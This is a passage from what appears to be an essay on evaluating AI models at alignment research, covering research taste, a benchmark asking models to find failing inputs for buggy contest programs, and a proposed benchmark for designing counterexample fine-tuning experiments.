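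*Can we safely automate alignment research?* makes a similar distinction, with more optimism about automating research that people can check with experiments or formal methods than about automating conceptual work. But feedback can't explain the whole difference, since TASTE also tests a different skill, choosing a direction instead of pursuing one. Political science shows a similar gap between the two skills. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

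### Finding counterexamples

Searching for counterexamples is closer to adversarial testing than either benchmark is. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) gave language models incorrect programs submitted to Codeforces, a programming contest site, and asked for an input on which each program fails. For example, a program might find the largest number in a list by starting from 0 and replacing it whenever it meets a larger number. This works on most lists, but for −3 and −1 the program returns 0 instead of −1. The model has to work out what the programmer assumed, and a computer can then check its answer by running the code.

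The models often failed to find the errors, even when they also had a correct program to compare with. These failures from early 2025 are a poor guide to what current models can do, because by November 2026, as Hall and Myers note, AI was rapidly solving very complex open problems in mathematics.

But models' success at mathematics or programming doesn't show how well they would find counterexamples to a theory of fine-tuning. *Can Language Models Falsify?* points out that many scientific hypotheses are hard to put into a form that code can check. The claim that a model will adopt a harmful persona is hard to check this way because, to test a proposed counterexample, someone has to build the dataset, train the model several times and decide whether its answers count as harmful.

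TasteVal's setup could be adapted to measure how well models design adversarial test cases. A model would receive a fixed computing budget and a theory with a stated scope, then design fine-tuning experiments for a separate coding model to run. The designing model would get credit only for failures of the theory that lie within its scope and recur in new training runs.
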